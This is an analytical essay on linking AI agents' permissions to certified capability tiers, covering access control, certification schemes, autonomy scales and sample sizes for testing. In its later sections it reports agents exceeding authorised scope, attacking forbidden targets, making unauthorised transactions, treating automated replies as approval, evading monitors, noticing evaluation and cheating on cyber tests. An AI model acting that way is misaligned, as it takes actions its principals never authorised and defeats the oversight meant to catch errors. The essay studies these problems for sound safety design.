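# Tying an AI agent's permissions to its certified capability: tiers, escalation and enforcement

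## The problem and the terms it uses

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and credentials through which it acts. A company might use one to handle its invoices. The agent reads each supplier's bill, finds the matching purchase order, enters the amount in the accounts and schedules the payment. Suppose the company first tried it on a few hundred ordinary bills, all from domestic suppliers, in the same currency and with purchase orders. The agent handled them well, so the company gave it a login to the accounting system with the right to enter bills and release payments. Some weeks later, a bill arrives from a foreign supplier, in another currency, with a credit for returned goods deducted and no purchase order.

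Nothing stops the agent from paying it. The accounting system checks whose login a request comes from and which operation it names, and this request matches the others on both. Nobody has tested whether the agent can handle a foreign credit note. It may well get it right, but it may also enter the credit as a debt and pay too much, and the company might not find out until the annual audit.

One proposed remedy is to test agents before they start work, certify each at a level that reflects what it can do reliably, and make a job's permissions available only to agents with a high enough level. Companies have tied permissions to jobs for decades, and the theory behind this practice is well developed. But certified levels for AI agents, and the link between those levels and permissions, exist mainly as proposals.

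### The agent and its principal

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, takes as its unit of analysis a configured system with four parts: the model, the harness, the environment, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The delegating party is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The invoice agent's principal is the company. The supplier has a stake in what the agent does because it wants to be paid, but it is not a principal because it has not delegated any authority to the agent.

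The division matters for testing because a test result applies to the whole combination. Zhu and Cai point to SWE-agent, a programming agent whose designers built special commands for searching, editing and testing code. The designers argued that the choice of interface materially shaped the agent's behaviour. If that is right, a company that changes the harness of its invoice agent, or merely adds a tool, has a somewhat different agent, and the old test results may no longer apply. Zhu and Cai also note that a model can reason well without having any authority to act, and that a weak model can be given broad credentials.

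### Roles, permissions and least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that agents reach a company's data and systems through access controls that engineers designed for people and services. Role-based access control is one of the best established. A permission is the right to perform a given action on a given resource, such as entering a bill in the supplier ledger. A large firm has too many employees and permissions to match them individually, so it assigns permissions through roles. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) defines a role as a job function or title that carries some authority and responsibility. An administrator attaches permissions to each role and assigns users to roles. When a clerk moves to another department, the administrator changes the clerk's role without changing any role's permissions.

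The simplest version of the model has a set of users U, a set of roles R, a set of permissions P, and two relations between them. Permission assignment (PA) is a list of permission–role pairs, and user assignment (UA) is a list of user–role pairs. A user opens a session, activates some of the roles that UA allows, and may then use every permission that PA attaches to at least one active role, and no others. For example, a request to release a payment goes through if one of the user's active roles carries that permission.

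Richer versions add hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of junior ones, and constraints, which forbid some assignments. Sandhu and colleagues' main example of a constraint is that most organisations don't allow the same person to be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager, because the combination makes fraud possible.

According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, American standards bodies adopted a version of the model as an industry standard in 2004. The model can include an AI agent without modification. Sandhu and colleagues treat a user as a human being for simplicity, but note that the concept could be extended to intelligent autonomous agents such as robots. The company can therefore list the invoice agent as a user and assign it the accounts payable role.

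The traditional rule for deciding how many permissions a role should carry is the principle of least privilege. NIST's glossary of security terms defines it as restricting access "to the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks", and applies it to users and to processes that act on their behalf. Restricting what an account can reach limits the damage an error or an intruder can do with it.

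Organisations rarely achieve this in practice, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. One reason is that roles are coarse. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), which uses "capability" to mean a permission, not an ability, gives the example of two agents in an engineering department. One summarises a short documentation file and the other traces a fault in a live system, but a lookup by role gives both the same maximum access.

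*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that enterprises settled for role-based permissions because no one could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task, however, arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out a permission set when someone assigns the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends matching permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything beyond it.

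Agents don't seem to keep to the minimum privilege on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a higher-privilege tool in over 30% of cases, even though a lower-privilege one would have done.

### Competence, which both ideas take for granted

Under the strictest form of least privilege, the agent handling the foreign bill can read only that document, make one entry and release one payment, and it loses all three rights after an hour. The agent has exactly the access the task needs, but it can still get the task wrong, because least privilege matches access to the task without considering whether the agent can do it. Tight permissions are still useful because they limit the loss to a single bill, but they don't make a mistake on that bill less likely.

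Role-based access control comes closer to tying permissions to competence. Sandhu and colleagues write that organisations assign users to roles according to their responsibilities and qualifications, and Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn use almost the same words in *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)*. Sandhu and colleagues also distinguish competence from authority, using the example of Jane Doe, who may be competent to head several departments but heads only one.

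In the formal model, though, a qualification is only the administrator's reason for adding a user-role pair to UA, and the model does not record that reason. The closest it comes to checking competence is the prerequisite role, a constraint that lets a user take on role A only if they already belong to role B. For instance, a project might allow only members of its team to become testers. This constraint still checks only role membership, so someone must have judged competence at the start of the chain.

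This was reasonable to leave out for human staff. Employers have diplomas, interviews, references and probation periods to judge competence, and a clerk who has never seen a foreign credit note will usually ask someone. An agent has none of these safeguards unless somebody builds them.

Identity is another difficulty. Sandhu and colleagues warn that some of their constraints work only if each user identifier corresponds to exactly one human being. An agent's identifier can stay the same while a supplier replaces the underlying model. According to *AI Identity* (2026), current authentication methods check a container, such as a token or a signed credential, but not the model's weights or standing instructions. An administrator who gave "invoice agent" the accounts payable role in March may therefore have a materially different agent in that role in June, under the same name and login.

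The proposed substitute for the diploma is a certificate, a checkable statement that a specified version of an agent met stated tests under stated conditions. (Security engineers also use the word for a credential that proves identity.) *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a developer submit a working agent to an independent body, together with a written argument about its behaviour, and that the body run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. If the agent's technical specification or working environment changed, the developer would have to repeat the procedure.

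The certified scope is the set of tasks, tools and conditions that a certificate covers. For the invoice agent, it would be domestic bills in one currency with a purchase order, in that accounting system, with that model and harness. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines a formal counterpart, the "operational envelope", which includes the subject areas in which the agent may reason, the safety properties that must always hold, and the actions the agent has authority to perform. Permissions are easier to handle separately from what was tested, because two companies could rely on the same test results and still want to grant quite different permissions.

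A capability tier is a level that an assessor assigns to an agent based on evidence of what it can do reliably. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) contains a scale of this general kind, which starts at C1 with systems such as pattern-recognition models and limits how far an agent at each level may act without human approval. A tier is useful because an administrator can compare it with a threshold, but it is a crude summary. It is a single rank that does not list the particulars of an agent's certified scope, so an agent with a high tier can still receive a bill outside that scope.

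### Ruan's three questions

Ruan (2026) gives the clearest statement of the gap between tiers and roles, which he lists among the open problems in his own design. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* proposes a blockchain-based platform on which agents do business with one another under enforceable contracts. Three branches share authority over each task: Legislation sets its terms, Execution carries it out, and Adjudication checks the result. Outside auditors would test the agents and issue cryptographic certificates, which Ruan compares to a professional licence. But he writes that "no formal correspondence has been established" between the tiers on these certificates and the permissions that go with roles in the three branches.

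Ruan asks for a mapping with three components: a minimum tier for each role, an escalation protocol for work that requires a capability the agent's current tier does not cover, and an enforcement mechanism, on the blockchain in his case, that keeps a lower-tier agent from taking up permissions beyond its certified scope. His roles are specific to his platform, but the same questions apply easily to other settings. For accounts payable, the mapping would specify what tier an agent must hold before it may join, what should happen when the foreign bill arrives, and what prevents the agent from simply paying it.

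Role-based access control can already accommodate the minimum tier as one more constraint on user assignment (UA), which would reject any pairing of an agent with a role if the agent's tier is below the role's minimum. This rule is easy to write, but establishing a tier that deserves trust is much harder, as Ruan concedes. His specification does not define a set of tests, so results from different auditors are not comparable. It also lacks a certificate format and a procedure for renewal, suspension and revocation.

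The tests he sketches are mostly about threats. They cover resistance to hijacking by planted instructions, logical consistency under adversarial input, refusal of out-of-scope requests, and stability of the agent's identity over long sessions. Anyone who uses an invoice agent would want these results, but they would not show whether the agent can account for a credit in a foreign currency. A tier for accounts payable would therefore also need bookkeeping tests.

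A constraint on UA also takes effect when the agent joins the role, before the strange bill arrives, so escalation is needed. Ruan's phrase, "permission escalation protocol", could mean giving the agent extra permissions for the task or giving the task to somebody else. If the agent's tier is too low, it lacks ability, and extra permissions don't fix that. Escalation is more useful in the sense of passing a task or decision to a person or agent with the competence and authority for it.

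Ruan's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and he works for the NetX Foundation, the organisation behind the platform he proposes. His admission that the platform lacks this mapping is easy to believe, but it covers only one specification. He did not survey the field to establish whether anyone else had such a mapping, and related designs do exist on paper. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026), for example, describes a check of an agent's demonstrated capabilities against each engineering request before the agent receives any authority for the task. Ruan's three questions are useful mainly because they divide the problem well.

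### Two problems that look similar

The developer of a powerful model may want to know who a customer is before granting access, in case the customer plans to misuse the model, for example to write malware. Such a check uses evidence about a person, such as a name, employer and stated purpose, to detect bad intent. But a customer with an impeccable record can still give an agent work that is beyond its ability, and the company with the foreign bill is presumably such a customer.

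Deciding whether to release a model is different from certifying an agent for a role. The release decision usually comes before a company has put the model into a particular harness and given it a job, and it depends on the worst that anyone could do with the model. Certification depends on what the agent will reliably get right. A high score on a test of dangerous skills therefore counts against release, while a high score on a certification test counts in the agent's favour. A model can be safe to release partly because it is weak, but that weakness can also make it a poor choice for a job such as accounts payable.

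## Why capability alone does not settle what an agent may do

Suppose an assessor tests the invoice agent on foreign bills with credits and no purchase order, and the agent gets nearly all of them right. That result helps the company with two decisions but doesn't settle either. The first is whether the agent should handle such bills, since the company may prefer to leave them to a clerk who knows the foreign suppliers. If the agent does handle them, the second is whether it may release each payment itself or must wait for someone's approval.

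### Capability, authority and autonomy

Capability is what an agent can do, and authority is the right to act that its principal delegates to it. Permissions can exceed authority. For example, the invoice agent's login lets it pay foreign bills, although nobody at the company decided that it should. Allowed autonomy is how far the agent may act without a human's approval.

In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose a method for deciding whether to deploy an agent. An organisation needs evidence that the agent and the controls around it work for the task. It also needs permission under the relevant laws, contracts and policies, and a decision by someone accountable to accept the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others. Cuneo and colleagues have not tested whether the method improves decisions, but their example is useful because it sets autonomy for each action rather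 than for the agent as a whole. A fictional bank's assistant may look up a client's accounts freely but needs the client's approval for every payment.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision that a developer can make separately from capability. They give the example of a user who wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, its tools, its environment and the request stay the same, and only the user's part in the work changes. At the lowest of their five levels, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the middle level, the agent drafts the plan, does the reading and consults the user about direction. These examples are hypothetical, but they show that a developer can adopt a better model without giving it more autonomy.

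An agent's autonomy also differs from what its tools let it do. An agent that can only call a calculator may run unsupervised all day, while an agent with many tools may stop often to ask its user for feedback. A company can therefore restrict an agent by taking away tools and permissions, or by requiring approval before the agent uses them.

### ExxonMobil's two scales

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Haining Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil describe a procedure that rates an agent's capability on one five-level scale and sets its permitted autonomy on another.

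| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives or does simple reasoning when called, like a pattern-recognition model | Carries out the task and calls the agent for single steps ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide, for example by forecasting | Gives instructions, then decides and acts on the agent's advice ("instructions on") |
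| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that a human defines | Supervises the agent's actions across a workflow ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal, like advanced coding agents | Sets goals and limits beforehand and handles exceptions ("mind on") |
| 5 | Runs whole operations, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Sets policy and delegates operating decisions ("mind off") |

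An agent's capability level caps its autonomy level, so a C3 agent may run at A1, A2 or A3 but not at A4. A C3 agent can follow an instruction to analyse a dataset, while a C4 agent can break down the work itself. For example, it can take a request for a market report, find the data, run the analyses and write up the result.

On the autonomy scale, the agent first carries out work by itself at A3. A human must approve its actions at that level, or there must be a way to limit the harm, such as reversing the action. Reversibility depends on the application. A programmer can undo a change to stored code, but nobody can take back a command to a chemical process. At A4 no one approves individual steps, and some may be irreversible, so failures more often come from how people specified the goal and its limits. ExxonMobil expects most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

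Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest autonomy level they can consider. They then ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, how reversible the agent's actions are, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level, down to A1, where a human has full control. In the rare case that the risk is unacceptable even at A1, ExxonMobil should not deploy the application without redesigning it.

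ExxonMobil has run the underlying risk process for two years, with questionnaires and trained advisers, but the two scales are a recent addition. Zheng and colleagues leave the question of how much reviewers' ratings vary to future work.

### Two systems held below their ceilings

ExxonMobil has applied the scales to two systems it already uses. One finds and repairs gaps in a data platform that takes in live readings from drilling sensors. When someone requests a repair, a supervising agent calls on sub-agents to locate the gap, diagnose the cause from the logs and start a job that fills in the missing data. Each sub-agent would rate only C3 on its own, but Zheng and colleagues rate the combined system C4 because together the sub-agents pursue a goal through several stages.

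ExxonMobil runs its data-repair system at A3, one level below the system's ceiling. An unsupervised repair job can corrupt data that other systems depend on, sometimes without visible signs, so a human monitors the results and approves consequential actions. ExxonMobil could have restricted the system to A2 and left every repair to its staff, but it considers A3 justified because the repairs are reversible and people can independently check the output against the true state of the data.

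The other system advises oil and gas well engineers, who have about 20,000 free-text field reports to review each year. It searches reports and procedures, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3 because it sends each question to one specialist sub-agent and does not break down an open-ended goal by itself. ExxonMobil runs it at A2, so the system recommends while engineers decide and act. Nobody can undo a sizing mistake once the equipment is down the well, and there is no independent record to check the system's conclusions against.

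Reversibility is much less useful without a way to check the output. A data repair that silently corrupts other records is reversible in principle, but someone has to notice the fault first. The data-repair system has more autonomy than the oilfield adviser because its actions can be reversed and its output can be checked, while the adviser has neither protection. The data-repair system is also the more capable of the two, but its capability rating did not determine its autonomy.

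The invoice agent's work would divide the same way. A domestic bill has a purchase order to check it against, and a clerk can correct a wrong entry in the ledger. The foreign bill has no purchase order, and the company may struggle to recover an overpayment from abroad. Even if the agent scored equally well on both, the company could reasonably let it enter domestic bills on its own but only prepare foreign payments for a person to release.

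### The argument for a ceiling

Zheng and colleagues say little about why capability should cap autonomy. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. When nobody approves an agent's steps, the agent has to get more of the work right by itself.
2. An assessor can establish what level of work the agent does reliably.
3. An agent that is reliable on some tasks at a level will be reliable on others at that level.
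4. When the agent works under supervision, a human will catch its serious mistakes.

If all four hold, an organisation should let an agent act alone only on work within its tier, and supervise it on anything harder.

Unsupervised work clearly demands more of an agent, but how much more depends on the task. The agent with only a calculator would presumably rate C1 or C2, so ExxonMobil's cap would not let it act without supervision. Yet Feng and colleagues give it as an example of high autonomy, and letting it run does not seem reckless. Zheng and colleagues themselves allow a less capable system greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which is difficult to reconcile with a fixed cap. The cap makes more sense when applied to a specific task, because an agent should not do a task alone unless it can reliably do everything the task requires.

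The ExxonMobil levels also don't measure reliability. They describe kinds of work, so a C4 rating means that an agent can plan a workflow but doesn't indicate how often its plans succeed. Both published ratings are based on what the systems do and how their parts fit together, without test scores. The data-repair system limits each sub-agent's reasoning to three or four steps because language models are less reliable over longer chains. A tier used to justify permissions would need error rates as well.

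Test scores can be hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in 2026 that measured capability changes when evaluators let an agent use more computing power. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may come partly from breaking the rules.

An agent that is reliable at one task may be unreliable at another, even within a single field. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a model that OpenAI released in September 2026. In short security challenges, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion. A single cybersecurity tier would hide that difference.

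Supervision is the least examined part of the argument. ExxonMobil keeps the oilfield adviser at A2 so that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation. But if nobody can independently verify the system's output, the reviewer may also struggle to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Zheng and colleagues rely on the engineers' expertise and tacit knowledge. That may well be enough, but they don't report how often engineers catch an error.

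A capability tier works better as a reason to refuse autonomy than to grant it. A company shouldn't let an agent do a task alone if the agent can't do it reliably, but even when it can, the company still has to consider how much damage a rare mistake could do and who would answer for it.

### When more capability brings more restrictions

A competence ceiling rises as an agent improves, but AI developers also set dangerous-capability thresholds, which add restrictions as a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards as models reach higher levels, the highest of which is Critical. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them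 across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

In August 2026, before the release, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stronger security requirements, and began monitoring Astra wherever it ran as an agent. It later extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. The safeguards have to cover misuse by malicious people, and OpenAI also wants them to cover unauthorised action by the model itself.

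The two kinds of measure can support opposite decisions about the same agent's access. Suppose a company wants an agent to find and fix flaws in its servers. Astra would probably earn a high tier for the job, and a simple tier scheme would then give it access to more of the network. But that high score would reflect much the same skill that led OpenAI to impose restrictions. An invoice agent built on Astra may have the skill too, although its job doesn't require it and no bookkeeping test would reveal it.

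ExxonMobil's procedure caps an agent's allowed autonomy, A, at its capability level, C, and also requires the company to find the risk at A acceptable. That risk depends on capability as well as autonomy, so it can be written R(A, C). Upgrading an agent from C3 to C4 raises its ceiling from A3 to A4. But R(3, 4) may be greater than R(3, 3), because a more capable agent can do more damage with the same access, and the company might then have to move the upgraded agent down to A2. The procedure can deal with this if reviewers repeat the risk assessment whenever capability changes.

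A more capable agent may also be harder to supervise, and A3 depends on supervision. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitors, so it doesn't show that Astra evades them in ordinary work. Still, it undermines the assumption that an "eyes on" arrangement that worked for one model will work equally well for the next.

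Zheng and colleagues point out that an organisation can change an agent's autonomy without reassessing its capability. But when a supplier swaps in a stronger model, it isn't safe for the organisation to carry over the old model's autonomy without reconsidering it, even if every competence score went up.

### Ability and staying within scope

An agent can be good at a task and still do things its principal never authorised. The available comparisons of Astra and Sol on cyber tasks agree that Astra is more capable. On long security scenarios, Irregular measured an average success rate of 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI later tested both on a simulated company network, and that Astra took control of it in every completed run while Sol never did. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human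 defenders were present, but those conditions don't explain the difference between the two models.

The comparisons differ on which model stays within scope. OpenAI gave both models exceptionally hard security problems and planted a forbidden target nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol made a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. At launch, OpenAI cited a test of this kind, reporting 48% for Sol, and told customers they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

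AISI's results suggest the opposite. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the safeguards designed to block such activity.

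Both sets of results could be right, because the models faced different opportunities to go out of scope. OpenAI's test had only two planted targets, and OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero there doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. AISI's result is also limited, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it is unclear how far this affected its behaviour. But agents have also gone out of scope on live systems, in 10 of 122 runs in one set of AISI tests.

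Good behaviour under test is also hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which also examined Astra for OpenAI, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

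Clear instructions made a large difference. In AISI results that OpenAI published with the release, Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. AISI reported a much higher rate of 29.2% later that month, so the size of the drop matters more than the exact percentage. The company with the invoice agent therefore has good reason to write down which bills the agent may handle rather than leave the limits to its judgment. Even so, two failures in 500 would be too many if each released a large payment.

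A rule about when to ask for approval can also help. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, with scenarios designed to cause mistakes. Without instructions on when to ask, Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% and Astra at 6.8%. A policy that told them when to get the user's approval lowered the rates to 7.4% and 4.3%. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Luna, another of OpenAI's earlier models, reached 5.3%, slightly better than Astra without it. For this kind of error, a rule about approval made up for a less capable model, which supports Feng and colleagues' view of autonomy as a design decision.

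A rule that requires an agent to ask for approval works only if someone is there to answer. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, but they attacked less often. In ExxonMobil's terms, an agent that runs at A3 with nobody to approve its actions is running at A4.

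OpenAI has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra over this kind of problem. Punto Informatico, in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, linked the suspended launch to doubts about whether existing protections would be enough for future models. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report in September 2026, attributed the suspension to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to TRT Haber, in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI said that this model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests and that customers needed extra vetting for wider access. A company choosing a model for its invoice agent could have run all its bookkeeping tests on GPT-6.1 Astra without discovering that the model did not reliably stay within its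 authorised scope.

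## What a certificate must show, and when it lapses

A useful certificate makes a claim that someone could prove wrong. For example, it might state that version 4 of the invoice agent, with a given set of tools, correctly entered 299 out of 299 domestic bills in one accounting system. An auditor can check that, whereas "good at bookkeeping" is too vague to disprove. The company can also see that the test did not include foreign bills.

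*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard record of this kind for agents in banks. It describes the scope of a claim as S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C), where T is how autonomously the agent works, O is its domain and operating conditions, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls that contain it. Each entry can be tested and could prove false. For example, if a bank claims that staff approve every important action, but the approval log shows them accepting everything by reflex, the claim about autonomy is false. The record also includes the evidence, the minimum standards the agent met, the issuer and the period of validity.

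The evidence can come from an examination before the agent starts work, or from its record on the job.

### Examination before work starts

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an autonomy certificate, which would be based on examining how much an agent involves its user. The five levels are named after the user's role. An operator (L1) runs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator (L2) shares the planning and tasks with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant (L3) gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver (L4) only deals with obstacles, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. An observer (L5) can only watch the agent and switch it off.

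The developer submits the agent with an "autonomy case", a written argument that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. It is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. The outside body then runs private tests, which are presumably harder to tune an agent for than public ones. If the agent passes, the body issues a certificate for that level, and the developer stores it with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it. Otherwise the developer has to revise the agent or the case.

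An L4 certificate would give the company some assurance that the invoice agent stops for approval before a consequential payment, but none that it enters the right amount. A procedure that Feng and colleagues call assisted evaluation comes closer to testing that accuracy. The assessor sets a success threshold and first runs the agent without help. If the agent falls short, a standby user approves or rejects its actions, then adds feedback, and gets more involved each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The invoice agent might reach 99% on domestic bills by itself, but on foreign bills only when a clerk confirms how to treat a credit.

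It would be useful to know how much help an agent needs, but measuring this through assisted evaluation fits awkwardly with the rest of the proposal. The certificate is about how much involvement the agent asks for, yet assisted evaluation rates an agent L5 if it succeeds alone, even if its developer built it to ask before every payment. Feng and colleagues set out to separate capability from autonomy, and this procedure seems to mix them again. An assessor could report both, but as far as the proposal shows, nobody has yet tried the scheme in practice.

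*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* instead proposes testing an agent on the rules of its job. The agent's operational envelope, E = ⟨Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ⟩, consists of its permitted actions (Π), subject areas (Σ), safety properties (Φ), applicable regulations (Γ) and autonomy level (Λ). For example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file a report or escalate, but it may not approve a loan, and it must never tell a customer that the bank has reported them. A run complies with the envelope only if every step satisfies the permissions, subject limits, safety properties and regulations.

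Software generates the test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of the industry's concepts and rules. For each regulation, it creates at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. If a rule contains a number, such as a $10,000 reporting threshold, the software also creates cases just above and below that number. Other scenarios test calculations and resistance to attack. A language model then judges the agent's responses. The agent is approved if its pass rate is at least 95% and rejected if it is below 80%, and a human decides in between. The resulting trust certificate contains the envelope, the scenarios, the results, the verdict, the date and a cryptographic signature that ties it to one version of the agent.

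The pilot study mainly tested how well software can write the examination. It compared four ways of generating scenarios, using 1,800 scenarios and a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. The ontology method covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for a method that combines invented user personas with types of situation. Its lead over a plain prompt and over a prompt with retrieved text was not statistically significant. The framework requires 95% coverage for a valid certificate, but even the best method missed about half the requirements. The ontology method also showed no significant advantage in finding planted faults.

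No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass rate, and nobody has calibrated the thresholds against real incidents. The lead author founded the company that makes the platform under study, and the same person designed both the ontology and the checklist, so an independent replication would be more useful than usual.

A pass rate from a small sample is a weak basis for a verdict. The pilot's test suites had 30 scenarios each, so an agent would need to pass at least 29 to reach 95%. An agent that fails one scenario in ten on average would do that about 18% of the time. The pass rate also treats all failures alike, so the one permitted failure could be warning a suspect. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by refusing to issue a record when an agent fails a safety minimum, however good its average.

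### Promotion on the job

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* takes the other route. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a design in which every agent starts in the lowest tier regardless of its test results. The agent then earns permissions through its work. Software scores it from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions, and the score determines its tier:

- T1 (0–40): the agent can read and list data.
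- T2 (41–70): it can also write data, and a human approves high-risk actions.
- T3 (71–90): it can execute and modify, and the system flags anomalies for review.
- T4 (91–100): it has full access, and people audit its work afterwards.

To move up, an agent must stay above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window. The threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier, but an agent drops back only when it reaches the bottom. For example, an agent needs a score of 76 to enter T3 and can then slip to 71 before it is at risk of losing the tier. Without this gap, an agent near a boundary could switch back and forth between two sets of permissions.

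The score is a weighted average of five measures. The table works through an agent with a poor safety score.

| Measure | Weight | Agent's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 90 | 22.50 |
| Safety | 20% | 60 | 12.00 |
| Consistency | 20% | 90 | 18.00 |
| Compliance | 20% | 85 | 17.00 |
| Efficiency | 15% | 95 | 14.25 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **83.75** |

A total of 83.75 is well inside T3, but an agent with a safety score of zero and perfect marks on everything else would also reach T3, with 80. AWS therefore adds a separate safety floor and immediately demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its total. AWS doesn't give a number for the floor, so the permissions of the agent in the table are uncertain. With a floor of 70 it would lose permissions, while with a floor of 50 it could execute and modify. The safety score also depends on human judgment, and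 cannot exceed 70 if operators reject 30% of an agent's proposed actions.

AWS describes an architecture built from services it sells and gives no results from using it. One weakness in the design is that it scores the agent as a whole, so the invoice agent could earn T3 on 50 domestic bills and then have the same permissions for foreign ones.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an agent a separate tier for each skill. With a new skill, the agent first only observes a professional at work. It then writes drafts that a human reviews in full, moves on to outputs that a human approves before they take effect, and finally acts by itself under monitoring. Promotion depends on the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window that a human had to correct. This rate must be below a fixed threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. If the organisation has an automatic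 quality score, the agent must pass that too. A person must authorise every promotion, but demotion happens automatically when quality drops.

Read strictly, the improvement condition would hold back an agent with a perfect record, because an agent with no corrections three windows ago can't have fewer now. An exception would easily fix this.

A harder problem is that ρ counts corrections, which depend on the reviewer as well as the agent. If an agent gets 8% of bills wrong and the clerk notices a quarter of the errors, the recorded rate is 2%. If the clerk stopped checking, the recorded rate would be zero. For this reason, Weber and Taneja recommend periodic seeded checks, in which somebody plants known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them.

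The proof of concept doesn't test the promotion rule. It used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model producing answers and another scoring them. The results show that a high average can hide a much lower score on one measure. When the requests moved to a new topic, the average quality score was still 0.930, but the score for giving a clear and realistic next step was only 0.770.

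Whether examination or experience is the better basis for certifying an agent depends on how often difficult cases come up. An examiner can give an agent a hundred foreign credit notes in an afternoon, with no money at stake. A company that relied on experience might wait a year to see that many, and would have to check each one by hand. But real work includes cases that no examiner thought of. It seems sensible to use an examination to set the highest tier an agent can reach, and its record at work to decide when it gets there.

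### How many runs a tier needs

Suppose the company will accept a failure rate of no more than 1%. If the agent fails each bill independently with probability p, the probability that it gets through n bills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor who wants 95% confidence needs n to be large enough that an agent with p = 1% would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result. The smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 is 299. For a limit of 0.1%, it is 2,995. As a rule of thumb, a limit of p requires about 3/p runs with no failures.

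A single failure raises the number of runs required for the 1% standard from 299 to 473. Requiring 299 runs without a failure would also reject many good agents. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, would pass only 22% of the time, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would still be rejected about one time in four. An assessor who doesn't want to reject good agents must therefore plan for more runs and allow a few failures.

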